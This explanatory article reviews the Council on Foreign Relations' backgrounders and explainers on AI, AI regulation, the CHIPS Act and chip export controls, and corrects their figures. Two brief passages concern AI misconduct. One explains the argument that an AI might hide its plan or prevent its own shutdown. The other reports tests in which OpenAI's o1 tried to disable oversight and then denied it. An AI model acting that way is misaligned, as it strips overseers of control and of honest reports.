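# Council on Foreign Relations backgrounders and explainers on AI and semiconductors

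## What CFR's backgrounders and explainers are

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American think tank, membership organisation and publisher with headquarters in New York and an office in Washington, DC. It began in 1921 and has published the magazine *Foreign Affairs* since 1922, according to its *About CFR* page. Its website, CFR.org, also carries free articles explaining world affairs, under names such as "backgrounder" and "explainer". Some cover artificial intelligence (AI), the rules governments are writing for it, and the computer chips it runs on.

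The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) had 5,519 members in June 2026, including officials, executives, scholars, journalists and lawyers, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Its *Living Our Values* states that CFR takes no institutional positions on policy. But CFR also has more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows, whose job includes recommending policies. So a sentence that begins "CFR argues that" is usually wrong, because the argument belongs to a fellow.

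### Who pays for it

CFR took in $102.3 million of operating revenue in the year to June 2025, according to the accounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Grants and contributions provided $29.9 million, investment returns $29.1 million, *Foreign Affairs* $12.4 million, annual giving $11.2 million and individual dues $10.8 million. Corporate memberships and related income provided $7.0 million, about 7 percent of the total.

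Some of those corporate members make chips or AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Corporate Members* (2026) lists Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, along with Qualcomm, Microsoft, Salesforce and TikTok, as of July 23, 2026. All five are Bronze members, a level with dues of $50,000 and benefits that include a one-hour briefing from a fellow, a place at an annual conference and invitations to events. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report 2014* (2014) records that Facebook joined the programme and Google moved to a higher tier during the period it covers. Outside the programme, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, sits on CFR's board, and Nvidia and Google hosted an AI "boot camp" in Silicon Valley for CFR's major donors during the 2026 fiscal year.

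CFR says donors may not direct the outcome of any research or event. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Funding* page describes corporate dues as "unrestricted", meaning that CFR can spend them on anything it does. Nvidia's dues therefore pay for a small share of all CFR's work, including the website where it explains chip policy, but are not earmarked for any particular article.

CFR says that it accepts no corporate money for individual research projects, but it also attributes 4 percent of its think tank's funding to restricted corporate grants, meaning money for a set purpose. These statements would both be true if the grants support fellowships or whole programmes. Hyundai Motor Company recently made a gift of roughly this kind, $2.7 million for a fellowship in South Korea. Corporate funding is more relevant to the fellows than to the explainers, which come from a separate editorial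 department, CFR Digital.

### From an encyclopedia of terrorism to a general series

The backgrounders started as an online encyclopedia of terrorism that CFR published after the September 11, 2001 attacks. More than a decade later, CFR relaunched over seventy of them. The announcement, *CFR.org Now Offers Easy Access to Background on the News*, describes primers with added images, graphs and videos, which readers could browse by region, issue, date or series. Richard Haass, then CFR's president, recommended them to high school and college students and teachers. Robert McMahon, the site's editor, said the field of online "explanatory" journalism was competitive and that CFR's think tank gave the backgrounders an advantage. The editors also promised regular updates on subjects back in the news, such as the Islamic State, Boko Haram and the South China Sea.

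The relaunch probably took place in 2014, though the evidence is circumstantial. The announcement uses the name "Islamic State in Iraq and Greater Syria", which the group dropped at the end of June that year, and a backgrounder called "South China Sea Tensions" has a listed date of May 14, 2014. McMahon's remark about competition would also fit that spring, when Vox and the *New York Times*'s Upshot both launched.

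By then the series had long since expanded beyond terrorism. The entries in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Backgrounders* archive with listed dates from mid-2013 to late 2014 include several on militant groups, such as the East Turkestan Islamic Movement and the Mujahadeen-e-Khalq, but also "Driverless Cars", "What Is Internet Governance?", "U.S. Antitrust Policy" and "The Rise of Islamic Finance". The archive now has 1,004 items, so the seventy-odd primers of the relaunch were a small selection, and a reader who searches the archive will find many pieces that CFR never refreshed.

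Haass wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report 2018* (2018) that CFR served mainly "elites and specialists" for its first eighty-five years or so. In about 2008 it decided to also serve students and teachers, local officials, religious leaders, journalists at smaller outlets, and citizens who wanted to keep up. An earlier redesign of the website had already offered daily packages of background on the news, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Council Launches New Website* presented as a first stop for anyone interested in US foreign policy. Backgrounders suited the wider audience well, and by 2018 they were the most popular content on the site.

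### The formats

A backgrounder is the long form. Usually, a writer on CFR's editorial staff covers one subject under a series of questions or headings that explain what it is, how it came about, and what people dispute about it. The backgrounder assumes little prior knowledge, and CFR intends to update it as events develop. CFR's main explainer on AI is a backgrounder.

An In Brief is much shorter and covers a current issue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the CHIPS Act?*, about the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing, is a typical example. In about seven hundred words, it gives a one-sentence summary, a short introduction and three sections with headings, on what the law is, what it has done so far and what difficulties lie ahead. It reports what supporters and critics think of the law and makes no recommendations.

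Fellows write the expert pieces, which carry labels such as Expert Brief and Expert Take. These can be as short and easy to read as an In Brief, but their purpose is to argue for a position. In 2014, the senior fellow Thomas Bollyky wrote an Expert Brief called "How to Save Electronic Cigarettes", which argued that regulators should stop classing e-cigarettes as tobacco products. It also explained a good deal about how the United States regulated e-cigarettes, but only to support that proposal.

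Video explainers range from short vertical clips for social media to longer question-and-answer films. Fellows often present them. In one, the Asia specialist David Sacks answers questions about Taiwan's history and its importance to regional diplomacy. CFR lists these videos with written primers and podcast episodes under *Explainers*, so readers can infer a piece's aim from the label "explainer" on CFR.org, but not its author.

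The Daily News Brief is a weekday e-mail in which CFR's editors summarise the main international news in short items with links. It is useful for following events, but CFR does not revise old issues when the facts change.

CFR Education, a separate department with its own website, publishes "readings" for high school and college courses. These teach general concepts and regional basics, and CFR pairs them with classroom material such as discussion activities and role-playing simulations. A student who finds a backgrounder on a chip dispute too dense may do better to start with these readings.

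### Why the author matters

CFR's staff writers are supposed to explain a dispute so that a newcomer can follow it, while its fellows are supposed to take a position and argue for it to decision-makers. During the 2026 fiscal year, fellows briefed members of Congress and testified before them on export controls, semiconductor manufacturing and the security implications of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 report. On these subjects, fellows often take part in the debates that staff writers describe.

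Gina Raimondo, now a distinguished fellow at CFR, is the clearest case. She was US secretary of commerce under President Joe Biden, and her department distributed the CHIPS Act subsidies and administered the controls on chip exports. An article by her on whether those policies worked would draw on knowledge that no staff writer has, but she would also be judging her own record.

The staff explainers are still not perfectly neutral. Writers choose which critics to quote and which figures to lead with, and they rely on CFR's fellows for expertise, which McMahon presented as a selling point of the series. But an editor should correct a wrong number in a backgrounder, whereas a one-sided selection of evidence may be appropriate in an Expert Take. For a school essay or a news story, it is safest to cite a backgrounder for facts and to attribute a fellow's opinion to the fellow by name.

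CFR itself follows much the same practice. Its reading list for high school debaters, *2026 National Speech and Debate Association International Extemporaneous Topics* (2026), credits an Expert Take on energy security to Daniel Poneman, but labels a piece on the global water crisis as a backgrounder and names no author.

The formats have become somewhat harder to tell apart on CFR.org since CFR redesigned the site and moved it to new software during the 2026 fiscal year. The archive still shows the Backgrounder label beside every entry, but other labels are shown less consistently. For example, the CHIPS Act In Brief now also appears at a general "articles" address, without its format label and under the shared heading "By experts and staff".

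In its index of older work, the Council on Foreign Relations lists blog posts by fellows, interviews by staff and videos from 2014 all as "Article". Bollyky's Expert Brief on e-cigarettes, dated June 23, 2014, is also there, and only its title marks it as advocacy.

A reader can look up the name in the byline and see whether CFR describes the person as a fellow or as a writer or editor. Interviews need a little more care, since CFR credits the guest and the interviewer together. "Surveillance After Snowden", from January 2014, credits both Jonathan Masters of CFR's editorial staff, who asked the questions, and Andrew Weissmann, who answered them and whose opinions it presents.

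### Chips and export controls

CFR's writers use a few technical terms that newcomers may not know. A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, that conducts electricity better than glass but less well than copper. Engineers can adjust its conductivity. Manufacturers build tiny switches called transistors on a thin slice of the material, and a modern chip holds billions of them. In articles on trade and industry, "semiconductor" generally means the finished chip.

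AI needs advanced chips because it requires an enormous amount of arithmetic. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, mostly through multiplications that a suitable chip can do in parallel. Chips made with the newest manufacturing processes fit more transistors into the same space and do more calculations per unit of electricity, so a developer with only older chips must buy more of them, use more power and wait longer.

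An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires the seller to get a licence first. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, depending on the product, the buyer and the country. The US controls on advanced chips are aimed mainly at China. They also cover chipmaking machines and software, and they can apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

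## What the explainers say about AI and its regulation

The main explainer on AI is the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a backgrounder by staff writer Noah Berman. It covers eleven questions, and the latest events it mentions are from November 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is still a decent introduction to the debates about AI, but its account of the law is badly out of date, and a few of its factual claims were wrong when it was published.

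### From definitions to national security

Berman defines AI, roughly, as the ability of computers to do things that people associate with human abilities, and adds that no single definition exists. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, uses huge amounts of training data to produce statistically probable text, images or sound in response to a prompt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn and apply knowledge as humans do. Berman writes that AGI did not exist and that experts disagreed about what it would involve. A newcomer can follow these definitions but will not learn how the systems work. The article never mentions machine learning or neural networks, the methods behind almost everything it discusses.

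The history section briefly mentions the mathematicians Alan Turing and John von Neumann, but is mostly about funding. Berman explains that American AI long relied on research by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and other federal bodies. Private companies have since taken over, spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Berman says the Chinese government pays for most AI research in China.

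Berman is fairly optimistic about AI's effect on the economy. A third of the firms that the consultancy McKinsey surveyed in April 2023 said they used AI in some way, and Berman cites a forecast, without naming its source, that AI will add $7 trillion a year to global output within a decade. Berman describes both risks and possible benefits for jobs and the climate. Generative AI threatens office work such as accounting and technical writing, but it might help inexperienced workers catch up. Data centres use a great deal of energy, but AI could make other industries more efficient, and scientists in Mozambique already use it to predict floods.

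Berman then turns to national security, which many experts see as a contest between the United States and China. American policy, including limits on chip exports, has followed that view. The section also covers autonomous weapons, AI-piloted drones in Ukraine and the 2024 elections. It still describes those elections as upcoming, with more than seventy countries due to vote and experts fearing fake videos and personalised phishing e-mails.

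Several of the quotations come from CFR fellows. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow who is hopeful about AI, appears in three sections and is quoted last. Berman also quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, who argue that AI companies have become geopolitical actors and must help design any global rules. Berman gives Suleyman's job title, so readers can see his stake in the question, but no one in the article argues the opposite.

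### Extinction risk

Berman writes that many experts seem to think AI could cause human extinction. As evidence, Berman cites a one-sentence statement from May 2023 in which hundreds of AI leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In one thought experiment, someone tells a very capable AI to reduce harmful algae in the oceans. The AI does so by drawing oxygen out of the atmosphere, and people suffocate. It causes this harm without malice, because the instruction leaves out something people need.

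Berman also reports that many researchers find the scenario alarmist, and that some argue it distracts from present harms such as government use of facial recognition, Chinese repression, and chatbots that invent facts. Another example is tenant-screening software that disproportionately rejects people of colour because its training data is biased.

The article gives both sides a fair amount of space, but they address different questions. The sceptics argue about priorities, and someone could agree with them about surveillance and bias and still think that AI might kill everyone. The article uses the word "alarmist" but gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

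The backgrounder's case for worry also omits its most important step: it does not explain why people would not switch the machine off when oxygen levels began to fall. The usual answer is that an AI capable of such a plan would foresee being switched off and, since it could not then finish its task, would have a reason to hide the plan or prevent the shutdown. Critics doubt that real systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, or that developers would fail to notice. The case for worry depends on this disagreement, which the backgrounder does not mention.

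### Regulation as of late 2023

Berman reports that almost everyone involved agrees that AI should be governed but disagrees about how. In the United States, the Biden administration obtained voluntary pledges from fifteen technology companies to follow shared safety standards, which included offering their most advanced models for government review. In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that Berman describes as a framework for safe AI use across the executive branch. This description undersells the order, which went beyond the pledges by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government.

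In the EU, lawmakers were still working on a bill to require transparency and restrict AI surveillance, and some European leaders feared that it would hold back innovation. Berman was right that the bill was unfinished, since it was still in the final stages of adoption in January 2024, according to *What Does the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Actually Say?*, a summary by the American privacy group EPIC.

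The only sentence on China says its rules forbid discrimination and require AI to reflect "Socialist core values". It leaves out that China was regulating AI one use at a time, while the EU was drafting a single broad law. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified three main Chinese measures: a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on synthetic content and a 2023 draft on generative AI. Control of information was a central aim of all three.

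Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, quote the judgement that China was the first country with detailed, binding rules on common AI applications. They study the final version of the generative AI rules, which several Chinese ministries and departments issued in July 2023. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes the European Act as the world's first law on AI. The two claims are compatible if "law" means a general statute and not a set of ministerial measures.

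Internationally, Berman lists the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in May 2023 to develop a common standard, and a United Nations advisory board with American and Chinese members. Twenty-eight governments attended a summit in Britain that November and warned of "catastrophic" harm in a joint declaration. None of these efforts was binding, which Berman acknowledges only at the end, in a remark about the absence of robust global governance.

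The section on what governance should look like has dated less, because people still argue over the same options. Governments could limit the computing power available to developers. They could restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, though Berman reports critics' warning that this would reduce competition. They could also focus on discrimination and public understanding of AI, or set up an international body for military AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

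### Errors in the original

Berman describes John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, as a Stanford computer scientist. This is a small slip, since McCarthy was teaching at Dartmouth College when he used the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, and he did not join Stanford until 1962. The definition Berman quotes comes from an essay McCarthy wrote decades later. The slip appears in one of the opening sections that the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Is AI Changing the World?* recommends to students.

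Berman's claim that computing power "has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012" is worse. The figure comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis that measured only the computation used to train the largest AI models. By 2022, the research group Epoch had put the doubling time at about six months.

Over ten years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies the total by about 42 billion, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about a million. Elsewhere in the same article, Berman says that computing power grew five billion times in the past decade, which matches neither rate.

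Two claims about jobs are also inaccurate. Berman cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the claim that AI could replace a quarter of jobs "around the world". The OECD's estimate was only for its member countries and covered automation in general as well as AI. Berman also writes that inexperienced call-centre workers gained twice as much productivity from AI as their experienced colleagues. The gap in the study was much larger, because novices gained about a third and the most experienced workers gained almost nothing.

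### What events have overtaken

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, so the backgrounder no longer describes current American policy.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August. Most rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Readers can check these dates on the Commission's website.

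China has kept adding rules. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content, which goes well beyond Berman's one sentence.

Berman also reports the view that AI only repackages existing information. That was debatable in 2023, and Berman's own example of DeepMind's AI predicting the shapes of proteins already counted against it. It is untenable now that AI systems have proved new mathematical theorems.

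### The missing explainer on AI rules

CFR does not appear to have a staff explainer devoted to AI rules in the United States, the EU or China. Its listings for 2024, 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 contain no such title, but many entries are untitled, so one could be among them. In March 2026, CFR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* archive page had 217 results, and most of the bylines on it belonged to fellows.

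The nearest substitute is *Regulating AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations classroom exercise in which students play members of the National Security Council and advise the president. Its briefing is much more current than Berman's. It covers the repeal of Biden's orders, Trump's AI Action Plan and the fight over state AI laws. In that fight, the administration set up a task force to challenge the states in court and tied some federal funding to states limiting their regulation of AI. The briefing also covers the EU's outright bans on some uses of AI, such as social scoring.

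In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulating AI*, students choose between an international regime, federal regulation and limited governance, each with drawbacks. A March 2024 version had a milder third option, holding off on regulation for the moment. The current version's third option includes rolling back existing rules and stopping the states from making their own.

The briefing has its own mistakes. It dates enforcement of the EU AI Act to summer 2026, more than a year after the first bans took effect. It also says that "no binding AI regulations exist", right after a paragraph describing European and Chinese ones. CFR Education presumably means international regulations, but the Council of Europe had opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024.

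The explainers do not properly compare how different governments regulate AI. *The global race for AI* (Barfield, 2025), written for the news agency AFP, gives a short comparison, with the lightly regulated United States at one extreme and the EU's complex rules at the other. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* compares the EU, the United States and China up to early 2026.

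### How the fellows fill the gap

*How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, January 2026) is the broadest of the many pieces CFR's fellows have written on AI policy. In it, six fellows each say what they expect of the year.

Kat Duffy's contribution comes closest to an explainer on regulation. Duffy expected governments to start enforcing AI rules seriously in 2026 and listed what was due: the EU's high-risk requirements in August, an amended Chinese cybersecurity law that mentions AI for the first time, and state laws in Illinois, Colorado and California. The list is useful, but it omits the proposed delay to the EU requirements and gives the wrong fine for breaching them. Duffy cites the AI Act's maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, which applies to banned uses; the limit for breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or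 3 percent.

Duffy also asks who is responsible when an AI system acts on its own. The law could treat such systems as "legal actors" with duties or as "legal persons" with rights, and countries with permissive rules might attract AI investment just as offshore financial centres attract capital. To show that the question is urgent, Duffy cites safety tests in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight and then denied doing so, but doesn't mention that the model did this in only about 5 percent of the relevant test runs.

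Chris McGuire thinks AI may be entering a "takeoff", with progress fast enough to transform the economy and national security. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete programming tasks that take experts nearly five hours, though with 50 percent reliability. Two years earlier, models could complete tasks that take experts two minutes. McGuire suggests that Washington consider a global agreement to stop the spread of certain extremely advanced capabilities, and he expects domestic regulation to be difficult if Chinese firms catch up.

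Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity, is more doubtful on both counts. Horowitz considers superintelligence unlikely in 2026 and, given the Trump administration's approach to foreign policy, a large binding international agreement unlikely too. The practical decisions will be made in technical standards bodies, where American companies and officials must choose whether to attend and counter China's proposals.

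Vinh Nguyen writes that more than 80 percent of American workers use AI tools their employers have not approved. Nguyen recommends that organisations provide approved channels for such tools, continuously check the identities of AI agents and require code to be reviewed before it is used.

Adam Segal says less about rules, but warns that people in Washington bring up China in every argument about regulation while knowing little about what happens there. He also calls private companies the main drivers of China's AI economy, which is in tension with Berman's account of a state-funded effort.

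Jessica Brandt asks whether the United States will fund the diplomats it needs to shape international norms, and whether allies will cooperate while Washington criticises their rules. She also rejects the idea of a single AI race with China and compares the competition to a decathlon. McGuire, by contrast, expects a consensus that maximising America's lead is a vital national interest. It would be hard to identify a single CFR position among the six of them.

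The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 listing includes pieces by its fellows assessing Trump's executive order on AI oversight (June 2) and advising on the design of an American AI regulator (July 23). Neither subject existed when Berman wrote, so a newcomer would have to learn about both from fellows who are making recommendations.

The Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. CFR published "DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction" on January 31, 2025, under the byline of its president, Michael Froman. The summary on CFR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* topic page describes the piece as fellows' views on the global reaction and on competition with China. In a podcast episode listed on the same page, Segal discusses how the model challenged the belief that the United States leads in AI. McGuire, Horowitz and Brandt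 returned to the company in April 2026, after it released its V4 model. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so it is an obvious test for the restrictions on open-source AI that Berman described in 2023, but the backgrounder does not mention it.

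## What the explainers say about chips and export controls

CFR's staff writers have published two short explainers on American subsidies for chipmaking, but they give the export controls on chips only a few sentences. CFR's fellows explain the controls in much more detail, and most also argue for keeping them.

### Two In Briefs on the CHIPS Act

Both staff explainers are about the 2022 CHIPS Act. *What Is the CHIPS Act?* covers events through April 2024. CFR's *The CHIPS Act* dates from later that year but before the presidential election, since one of its headings is about how Kamala Harris and Donald Trump view industrial policy.

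The explainers give much the same account. The United States made close to 40 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and now makes about 12 percent, while Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Chip shortages during the pandemic hurt the world economy, and a war over Taiwan could do far more damage.

The American figures are roughly right. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a report for Congress, puts the American share of manufacturing capacity at about 36 percent in 1990 and 10 percent in 2020. But CFR also puts Taiwan's share of all chips at more than half in one In Brief and more than 60 percent in the other. Those numbers fit contract manufacturing, where a company such as Taiwan's TSMC makes chips that other firms designed. Taiwan had only about a fifth of the world's total chipmaking capacity in 2020.

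The forecasts come mostly from people with a stake in the law. The Biden administration expected the United States to make 20 percent of the most advanced chips by 2030, and later forecast nearly 30 percent by 2032. Some economists expected more than forty thousand new manufacturing jobs, and the memory-chip maker Micron promised nine thousand at its plant in New York. CFR quotes critics who call such promises misleading and point to disappointing results from earlier subsidies.

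Other critics objected to the law itself. Some conservatives called it a corporate handout, antitrust advocates feared it would strengthen the largest companies, and some lawmakers worried about the plants' energy use. A South Korean minister complained that applicants had to submit business information and childcare plans. Companies that take the money also cannot expand their factories in China for ten years, though some Republicans thought this rule had large loopholes.

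### What the law costs

CFR.org has three different figures for the cost of the CHIPS Act. In the AI backgrounder, Berman writes that the law directs $280 billion toward semiconductors. The later of the two In Briefs cites about $280 billion for the technology sector, including more than $70 billion for chips. The earlier In Brief cites $53 billion in incentives, including $39 billion for factories.

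The $39 billion is to help companies build or expand chip plants. Congress added $11 billion for chip research and smaller sums for defence, training and international cooperation, for a total of $52.7 billion, according to Sargent and colleagues. A tax credit for investment in chip plants, which CFR values at about $24 billion, brings the total for chips to about $77 billion. Most of the rest of the act's money, about $200 billion, is for research in fields such as AI, quantum computing and robotics, according to Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

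Berman's statement therefore overstates the money for chips more than threefold. The later In Brief has the right totals but describes the whole $280 billion as subsidies and tax incentives, which is true only of the chip money. Congress authorised most of the research money but still had to vote the funds each year, and it has since voted much less than the law allowed.

The $53 billion figure in the earlier In Brief is correct, but the Council on Foreign Relations calls the $39 billion programme the CHIPS for America Fund. That is the name of a larger fund, which also pays for the $11 billion of research. The tax credit will probably cost more than $24 billion, since it has no overall cap and Congress raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent in 2025.

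### Does the United States make advanced chips?

The earlier In Brief says the United States "does not produce any higher-end chips today". This was too sweeping even in 2024, because Intel was making modern processors in Arizona and Oregon, though with older processes than TSMC's best. The later In Brief says, more carefully, that the country makes none of the most advanced types of chips.

Both statements are now out of date. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing process, and lower numbers are newer.) In October 2025, the plant produced its first wafer for Blackwell, then Nvidia's leading line of AI chips. Intel also started production in Arizona that year using 18A, a process meant to compete with TSMC's newest. Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced chips, so CFR's point about the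 danger of a war there holds.

### What happened to the grants

Most of the awards in the In Briefs were preliminary. The Commerce Department first signed a non-binding agreement with a company, then examined the project and negotiated the final terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the final awards, some of which are much smaller.

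| Company | Amount in the In Briefs | Final award | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.5 billion in grants, $11 billion in loans | $7.9 billion, no loans | Government stake in the company; Ohio plant delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion in grants, $5 billion in loans | $11.6 billion, including loans | Larger investment; second Arizona plant moved up from 2028 to 2027 |
| Micron | More than $6 billion | $6.2 billion | Increase to $6.4 billion; New York plant delayed from 2028 to 2030 |
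| Samsung | $6.4 billion | $4.7 billion | No announced change to the award by July 2026 |

The difference in loans is especially large. The later In Brief reports almost $29 billion in loans, but the final awards included only $5.5 billion, alongside $30.7 billion in direct funding for nineteen companies. Twelve other companies with preliminary agreements still had no final award in June 2026.

In March 2025, Trump asked Congress to repeal the law and said he would renegotiate the awards. The biggest change so far came in August 2025, when the government agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for 9.9 percent of its shares, and freed the company from the construction milestones in its original contract. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no publicly cancelled or reduced awards.

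CFR attributes the early delays to high costs, supplier problems and a shortage of skilled workers. The Congressional Research Service adds two causes that make the subsidies look less effective. Some companies, including Samsung and TSMC, apparently held back projects while they waited for federal money. Intel put off its Ohio plant partly because it lacked customers, a problem that a construction grant cannot fix.

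### "Made in China 2025"

CFR's *Is ‘Made in China 2025’ a Threat to Global Trade?* is a backgrounder by staff writers James McBride and Andrew Chatzky on China's ten-year plan to build up its high-tech industries. Only a few sentences are about chips. China accounted for about 60 percent of world demand for chips but only 13 percent of supply, and the government encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign chip firms for their technology. The backgrounder's coverage ends in 2019, before the main American controls on AI chips and before the plan's results were known.

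McBride and Chatzky also write that China aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in high-tech industries by 2025. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for a congressional commission on China, says the target was actually for basic components and materials across the economy. For chips, a semi-official roadmap projected that local suppliers would meet half of domestic demand by 2020. Local suppliers met about 17 percent that year, and the study forecast about 30 percent by the end of 2025.

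China did much better with older kinds of chips. Its share of world capacity for basic processors made with 28-nanometre or older technology rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Blaugher and colleagues put state-led investment at over $150 billion by 2024, about three times the CHIPS Act funding. They think export controls on chipmaking machines probably slowed China's progress on advanced chips, but they also blame the high cost of entry and the lead of established firms.

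### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious chip controls on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, explained them the same day in CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025).

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not expect to get any. All other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could by default import up to 50,000 advanced chips each. A company from one of these countries that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years for data centres there, enough to train models about a year behind the best.

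American cloud companies that met the standards faced no limit on the number of chips, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of allies. The rule also restricted cloud services for Chinese companies and required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models, but it did not restrict open models.

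Horowitz explains most of this clearly but makes a mistake about small orders. He writes that each country could import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips outside the caps, but the exemption applied to each buyer, which made it far more generous.

This is the most neutral of the fellows' pieces on chips. Horowitz sets out the administration's aims and makes no recommendation. He cites Ken Glueck, an executive at the software company Oracle, for the opposing case. Glueck argued that low caps would give most of the world's market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, much as had happened with 5G networks. Horowitz notes the counterargument that Huawei struggled to make good AI chips in large numbers. Microsoft's president expected his company to meet the security standards.

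Horowitz warned that the rule's survival depended on Trump. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing the rule, according to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, and the older controls on chips for China stayed in force.

### Selling the H200 to China

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* contains responses from three fellows. The introduction wrongly says that Nvidia could sell only to approved "U.S. customers". Trump meant approved customers in China, as one of the fellows writes later in the piece.

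Horowitz calls the decision part of a softer policy toward China. He argues that it will help Chinese firms build better models and more data centres. He also worries about military uses, since many American commanders believe China wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. He adds that China might refuse the chips and hold out for better ones.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wants the controls restored. He argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, so American policy can slow it down only through chips. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip previously available in China. A large enough cluster of H200s could train leading models, even though each chip is weaker than a Blackwell.

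Zongyuan Zoe Liu objects mainly to Washington's decision to relax the controls after imposing them, which gave China both a reason to become self-sufficient and the chips to help it do so. China also learned that the United States backs down under pressure, which weakens future threats. Liu believes the United States cannot stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, whereas McGuire believes controls can hold China back for years. If Liu is right, the controls McGuire wants can delay China but cannot preserve the American lead.

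None of the three defends the sale. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes that case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), which argues that the ban was giving China exactly what it wanted and that China would get good American chips but not the best. The usual reasoning behind the first point is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which can then use the revenue to develop better chips.

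### McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia

A week after Trump's announcement, McGuire disputed the claim that Huawei was catching up with Nvidia. In CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he compares the two companies' published plans using total processing performance, a measure from American export rules. It is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second, weighted by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the end of 2027.

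McGuire then multiplies performance by production. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. He uses the top of that range as his middle case and doubles it for his high case. For Nvidia, he starts from a statement by its chief executive and assumes 50 percent annual growth.

| Year | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, middle case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
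|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5 percent |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 1 million | 2 million | 4 percent |
| 2027 | 10.1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 2 percent |

In McGuire's high case for 2027, Huawei makes about 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia but supplies only 2 percent as much computing power. The production numbers are disputed, but Huawei would remain far behind even if it made several times as many chips as he assumes. He attributes the gap to export controls on chipmaking machines, which have left Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, stuck at 7 nanometres.

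McGuire acknowledges that he leaves out other chipmakers, such as Google and China's Cambricon, and relies on advertised performance instead of tests. He thinks better data would make the American lead look even larger, which is plausible. His most striking claim is that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, will be less powerful than its current best, the 910C. This is true on his measure, but the claim is weaker than it sounds because Huawei designed the 950 to work with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a compact format that the 910C does not support natively. Much AI work now uses this format, and the new chip may well be faster at it.

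The comparison is a good answer to the argument that the ban helps Huawei, at least in the short run. If Huawei already cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, losing some of them to Nvidia would barely affect its output. The comparison is less useful for judging the long run, when a secure home market could help pay for better chips and Chinese chipmaking machines.

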